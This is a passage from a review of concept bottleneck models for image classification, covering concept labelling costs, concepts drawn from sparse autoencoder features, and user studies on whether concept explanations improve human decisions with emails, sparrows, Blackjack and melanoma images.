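| Shapes3d | 0.7% | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

On three of the four datasets, even a standard bottleneck trained on 340 labelled images had much better concepts than any model that relied on machine labels. Labelling 340 CelebA images for 39 concepts requires at most 13,260 judgements, which would take less than four hours at one second each. Labelling all 25,000 training images at that rate would take about 271 hours.

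Much of the gain on the celebrity and skin-lesion datasets comes from using a good pretrained network, since a plain linear classifier trained on the same DINO embeddings and labels did at least as well there as the Gaussian process. The Gaussian process did give more trustworthy probabilities on all four datasets. This helps a person decide which concepts to check, since scores of 0.95 that were usually wrong would lead them to check the wrong ones.

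The labelling saving in the bird result is smaller than it looks. If the labels were CUB's usual majority votes, all photographs of a species share the same labels, so labelling one in full fills in that species' row of the attribute-class table. A random sample of 340 photographs would include about 164 of the 200 species, so the method could do well by recognising the species and copying its row. With 112 concepts, labelling those photographs could take up to 38,080 judgements, more than the 22,400 entries in the whole table. The results for Shapes3d and CelebA are better evidence because their labels describe individual images.

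#### Getting more out of each correction

People also supply labels when they correct a model in use, and there too one answer can stand in for several. Seokhun Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, has a model learn a number of typical combinations of concepts, called latent classes. It still needs concept labels for training, but like the model of Hoffmann and colleagues, it updates the other concepts when a user corrects one. It multiplies the weight of each latent class by the probability of the user's answer under that class, then rescales the weights to add up to 1:

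new weight of class *k* = π_k*L*_k / Σₘ π_m*L*_m

Here π_k is the old weight and *L*_k is the probability of the answer. For example, a model might have two latent classes with equal weights, dark birds and pale birds. A black crown has a probability of 0.9 among dark birds and 0.2 among pale ones. For a black throat, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1. Before any correction, "black throat" has a probability of 0.45. If the user confirms a black crown, the weight of the dark class rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10) ≈ 0.82, and the probability of a black throat rises to about 0.67 without anyone checking the throat.

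On CUB, the model identified 72.4% of the birds before any correction, compared with 67.5% for a standard bottleneck, and it improved more with corrections than the other models tested. Its inference relies on which features usually occur together, so for a bird with a black crown and a white throat, a correct answer about the crown would make the model's prediction about the throat less accurate.

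### Taking concepts from the network's own features

A language model's list of concepts may include some that the images don't show and leave out others that matter. Some recent methods therefore start from a trained classifier and look for the concepts it already uses. De Santis and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's features, as in concept splitting. They then show GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate a feature, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't, and ask it to propose a name for the feature.

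The feature's name is only a guess, so GPT-4.1 labels up to 1,000 images for the named concept. About half of these images activate the feature. Some of the others look very similar to those that do, which forces the labeller to make fine distinctions. A new concept layer then learns the concept from these labels, rather than using the feature itself, and ignores every image without a label. On CUB, this produced 278 concepts for about $45, including the cost of naming them.

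To compare models fairly, they limited each one to an average of five concepts accounting for at least 95% of the contributions to a class score. Their model then identified 73.7% of the birds in CUB, compared with 58.1% for the label-free model and 76.7% for the original network. On ImageNet the figures were 72.2%, 62.2% and 76.2%. The limit matters because with ten or more concepts per prediction, random words did about as well on CUB as the real concept names.

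On CUB, the quality of the labeller affected the concept predictions more than the species accuracy. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open model, InternVL3.5, accuracy fell by only 2.3 percentage points, but the ROC-AUC of the concepts, measured against each labeller's own answers, fell from 0.90 to 0.74. On ImageNet, which has more classes, accuracy fell further, from 72.2% to 56.8%. Neither ROC-AUC shows that the concepts are right, because in each case the same model supplied the labels for training and testing.

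Other methods do without concept labels entirely. *DCBM* takes its concepts from image regions found by segmentation models, which divide a picture into objects and parts. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, start from a large dictionary of autoencoder features and keep only those needed to imitate an ordinary classifier, the teacher. In each round, they calculate the part *R* of the teacher's outputs that the chosen concepts can't yet reproduce. They find the images where this remainder is largest and the regions that the teacher relied on but the current concepts missed. Among the features active in those regions, they add the one with the highest score

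*s*ⱼ = ‖*c*ⱼᵀ*R*‖ / ‖*c*ⱼ‖,

where *c*ⱼ lists how strongly feature *j* responds to each image. A feature scores highly if it is active on the images where something is missing. In one run on ten kinds of everyday object, the eleventh round added a toothed chain, which improved the recognition of chainsaws.

Across six image datasets, AnyBottle needed 145 concepts on average and came within 0.4 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy. Choosing features at random took 231 concepts and left a gap of 2.1 points. Skin lesions were the hardest, requiring 135 concepts to reach even 90% of the model's final accuracy.

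The list is short enough for a person to check the names. At 20 example pictures per concept and one second per picture, 145 concepts would take about 48 minutes, compared with up to 55 hours for one of the dictionaries used in concept splitting. Stammer and colleagues recommend this check even though an automated system can propose names and test them on edited images.

They also warn that a listed concept helps to imitate the teacher but isn't necessarily a good reason for the prediction. If the teacher recognises guillemots partly by the water around them, AnyBottle may select water as a concept. A person who reads the list has a fair chance of noticing this, but testing whether the named concepts are present in each photograph would still require labels that neither the teacher nor the autoencoder can supply. The paper's own measure of concept quality measures only whether the images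 that activate a concept most strongly resemble each other, and they could do so without matching the concept's name.

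## Do concept explanations help the people who use them?

An explanation can name concepts that are in the photograph and locate them correctly, yet still not help the person reading it. Suppose a model mistakes a crow for a raven and gives "black wing" as the reason. The bird does have black wings, so the explanation would pass any test of presence or location, but it may persuade the user to accept the wrong species. Automatic scores don't measure this effect because they compare a model's output with labels, which don't record what a person decides after seeing an explanation.

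### How many concepts people can use

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested 125 crowdworkers on photographs of places such as bedrooms and kitchens. Participants marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts they could see in each photograph. The software used these marks to score four kinds of place, and the one with the highest score counted as the model's answer. Another group saw no concepts and guessed the model's answer from example pictures.

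| Explanation | Visible concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Model's answer identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the true concepts led to the model's answer, so perfect marking would have given 100% in the last column. People missed 28% of the visible concepts with the shortest list and 43% with the longest. With the longest list, they also spent about 1.4 seconds on each concept instead of 2.2, so they may have been hurrying. The longer lists may also have contained concepts that are harder to spot.

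After seeing how often explanations of each length matched the model, participants chose the length they would prefer. A third chose 16 concepts, 28% chose 8, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts. This limit is generous, because people already did worse at recognition with 16 concepts than with 8. The longest list tested for recognition had 32.

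The limit applies to the number of concepts a person reads for one decision. A model with hundreds of concepts can stay within it by showing only the few that contributed most, which may differ between species. But a concept that users never see is worth labelling only if it improves the predictions. If 32 concepts were enough for CUB instead of the usual 112, either kind of labelling would take less than a third as many judgements.

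### Emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 705 people recruited online, that tested whether concepts improve decisions. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each person judged ten items without learning whether the answers were right, and the model was right about eight of the ten.

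Both models used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds. Participants had one of four kinds of support. Their accuracy was:

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and concepts that users could switch on or off | 83% | 83% |

On the emails, every kind of support helped, with no reliable difference in overall accuracy between them. On the sparrows, only the groups that saw concepts did reliably better than people working alone. However, a direct comparison found no reliable difference between those groups and the one that saw only the prediction, so the improvement can't be confidently credited to the concepts. The best groups were only three percentage points more accurate than the model by itself.

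People used the switches largely as intended. On the sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts that disagreed with the dataset's labels and 5% of those that agreed. They were right about 88% of the birds for which they changed a concept, compared with 79% of the others. On the emails, changing concepts made no difference to accuracy.

About a third of the people who had switches never used them. Excluding these people raises accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, reliably better than the 79% with the prediction alone. However, people who try the switches may simply be more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because excluding people who never used the switches did not produce a comparable gain on the emails. But being careful may matter more with unfamiliar birds than with familiar emails, so the 86% is weaker evidence than the comparison between randomly assigned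 groups.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models can improve decisions when users are unsure of the answer, can easily identify the concepts, and actively work with them. They base this partly on comparing results on emails and sparrows, which also differ in many other ways.

Some of the sparrow concepts also had misleading names, which may have hindered users. To make the names easier to understand, the researchers showed CUB's "brown crown" as "crested head", and a concept for the colour of the nape (the back of the neck) as "warm-coloured eyebrow". A user who saw a crest and switched on "crested head" was therefore switching on "brown crown" in the model.

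When given the dataset's own values for all six concepts, the last layer correctly identified all 59 test birds. Simulated corrections would therefore have put accuracy at 100%, but people using the same controls reached 83%.

### What people do with the controls

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play Blackjack with advice from one of two bottleneck models. The concepts included the total value of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. One model recommended the best move 99% of the time and the other 81%. Each model was tested with four groups of 13 people.

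Seeing the concepts as well as the recommended move raised the share of good moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with the better model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the worse one. The p-value was 0.042 in a one-sided test, which checks only whether concepts help. A two-sided test, which also checks whether they harm, would have given about 0.08.

Half of the players could also change the concepts with sliders, but only 23 of these 52 did. About two thirds of their changes were what Furby and colleagues call feature adjustments, in which a player moved a slider more than once or left it at an intermediate value. These players were often exploring how the model would react. With the better model, their changes tended to make its advice worse because most of its concepts were already right. Simulated interventions omit this behaviour because the correct value is entered only once.

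Players agreed with the model's advice in 87% of games when they used the sliders and in 77% when they did not, but they were not reliably more accurate with the sliders. Furby and colleagues warn that this could be over-trust, but they counted agreement with any recommendation the model gave during a game, so a player who tried several settings had more chances to agree.

### Doctors and skin cancer

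Doctors can judge concepts that crowdworkers can't. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from ordinary moles in magnified photographs. The clinicians worked first without help, then with a model's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis, a list of the features behind it and outlines showing where those features were. The model diagnosed melanoma whenever it detected at least two melanoma features, so its diagnosis followed from the listed concepts.

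Clinicians' average accuracy on melanomas and moles was 66.2% without help, 72.3% with the model's diagnosis and 73.2% when they also saw its explanation. The 0.9-point gain from adding the explanation could easily be due to chance. Yet the explanation raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the model by 18%. A survey that asked only whether clinicians liked the explanations would have greatly overstated their usefulness.

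Fourteen dermatologists provided this model's instance-level labels by annotating 3,611 images, with at least two annotating each lesion. A feature counted as present if any annotator had selected it. One annotator had marked most of the moles as "melanoma simulator", and this became the model's most common reason for calling a lesion a mole. Many of the clinicians disagreed with that reason. When clinicians and the model both diagnosed melanoma, the clinicians' trust was higher if they had picked out the same features as the model, but there was no such effect for moles.

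Even experts often disagree about labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the features that two clinicians selected for the same image overlapped by 0.28 on average, and the model's overlap with the clinicians was 0.27. A doctor who thinks a displayed concept is wrong may therefore be disagreeing with another doctor's judgement rather than catching a mistake by the model.

A year later, a similar experiment did find a gain. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images, first with only a model's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with an explanation as well. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, which is less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist on average. The explanation always came second, so seeing the images again may have contributed, although the researchers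 cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly.

Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the better result. The new model was more accurate, and participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust. The new explanation also gave only the feature the model predicted with the highest confidence, whereas the earlier one included uncertain features. This last reason fits the crowdworker result, since the crowdworkers recognised more of the concepts when the list was short.

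But the new model produced the diagnosis and the features as two separate outputs, so that it could learn from images without feature labels. It was therefore not a strict bottleneck, and changing a feature would not have changed the diagnosis. The dermatologists may have benefited because the explanation drew their attention to a relevant part of the lesion. An explanation can evidently accompany better decisions even if the prediction doesn't depend on it.

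Furby and colleagues let doctors change the concepts, but only 12 took part, with ten images each. Doctors who changed at least one concept were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who changed none. The changes generally made the concepts more accurate but not the model's diagnoses, and only 14 of 93 changes altered the diagnosis. Every doctor saw concepts, so the experiment can't show whether seeing them helped.

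### Why the results differ

Comparing only people who had the model's prediction makes the experiments look more consistent:

| Experiment | Participants | Prediction only | Prediction and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, Bogani and colleagues | General public | 81% | 83% |
| Sparrows, Bogani and colleagues | General public | 79% | 82% |
| Blackjack with the better model, Furby and colleagues | Mostly university staff and students | 84.6% | 91.0% |
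| Blackjack with the worse model, Furby and colleagues | Mostly university staff and students | 78.1% | 81.4% |
| Skin lesions, Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | Clinicians | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Skin lesions, Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | Dermatologists | 79.9% | 82.7% |

Accuracy was higher with concepts in all six comparisons, by one to six percentage points. Differences this small are hard to distinguish from chance in groups of about 90 people, and harder still in groups of 13. The experiments therefore seem to differ mainly in whether the improvement was large enough to detect, rather than in whether concepts help.

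The largest gain came in Blackjack, where the concepts were right 99.8% of the time and almost completely determined the best move. A player who knows the standard strategy needs little more than the hand's total and the dealer's card. Skin features are less certain and determine the diagnosis less completely. With only 13 people in each Blackjack group, the size of the gain is uncertain.

The evidence on expertise is mixed. In the 2024 experiment, clinicians with more experience of magnified skin images gained slightly more from the explanations, and those who rarely used such images did worse with explanations than with the diagnosis alone. In the 2025 experiment, years of experience made no difference. The two experiments measured experience differently, and a doctor can practise for years without often using magnified images.

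### When the concepts or the prediction are wrong

Bogani and colleagues checked by hand which of the concepts shown with each sparrow were wrong, then looked at the birds whose species the model had predicted correctly. Among people who could see the concepts but not change them, each additional wrong concept multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.72. In other words, they tended to reject correct predictions because the reasons looked wrong. Among people who could change the concepts, the odds did not fall. The difference between the two groups was reliable, but neither trend was reliable on its own, and no bird had more than two wrong concepts.

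Plausible concepts may make a wrong prediction more convincing. Clinicians in the 2024 experiment accepted 63% of wrong diagnoses without an explanation and 68% with one, a difference that may be due to chance. On the emails, people accepted 45% of the model's wrong predictions when they saw only the prediction, but 32% when they also saw concepts they couldn't change. Without help, they judged emails more accurately than the clinicians judged skin lesions, so they may have been better at noticing when the concepts didn't fit.

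None of these researchers deliberately varied how many concepts were wrong while keeping the predictions the same. The comparison using the worse Blackjack model came closest, but that model's concepts and recommendations were both less accurate.

### The missing comparison

No study here compared class-level with instance-level concept labels. The sparrow model learned from concept labels assigned to whole species and the skin models from labels for individual images, but the models also differed in task, users and almost everything else.

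Bogani and colleagues also used only photographs in which every relevant body part was visible, and checked the labels by hand, so that species labels for hidden features wouldn't confuse participants. This excluded the photographs on which the choice of labels would matter most, so their results can't show how people respond when a model reports a feature that isn't visible.

A direct test would train one version of the same network on each kind of label, include photographs with hidden parts, and randomly assign each person to one version. It would need larger groups than the sparrow experiment, which had about 85 people in each and could not establish whether showing concepts was better than showing none. The difference between two versions of the same concepts may well be smaller.
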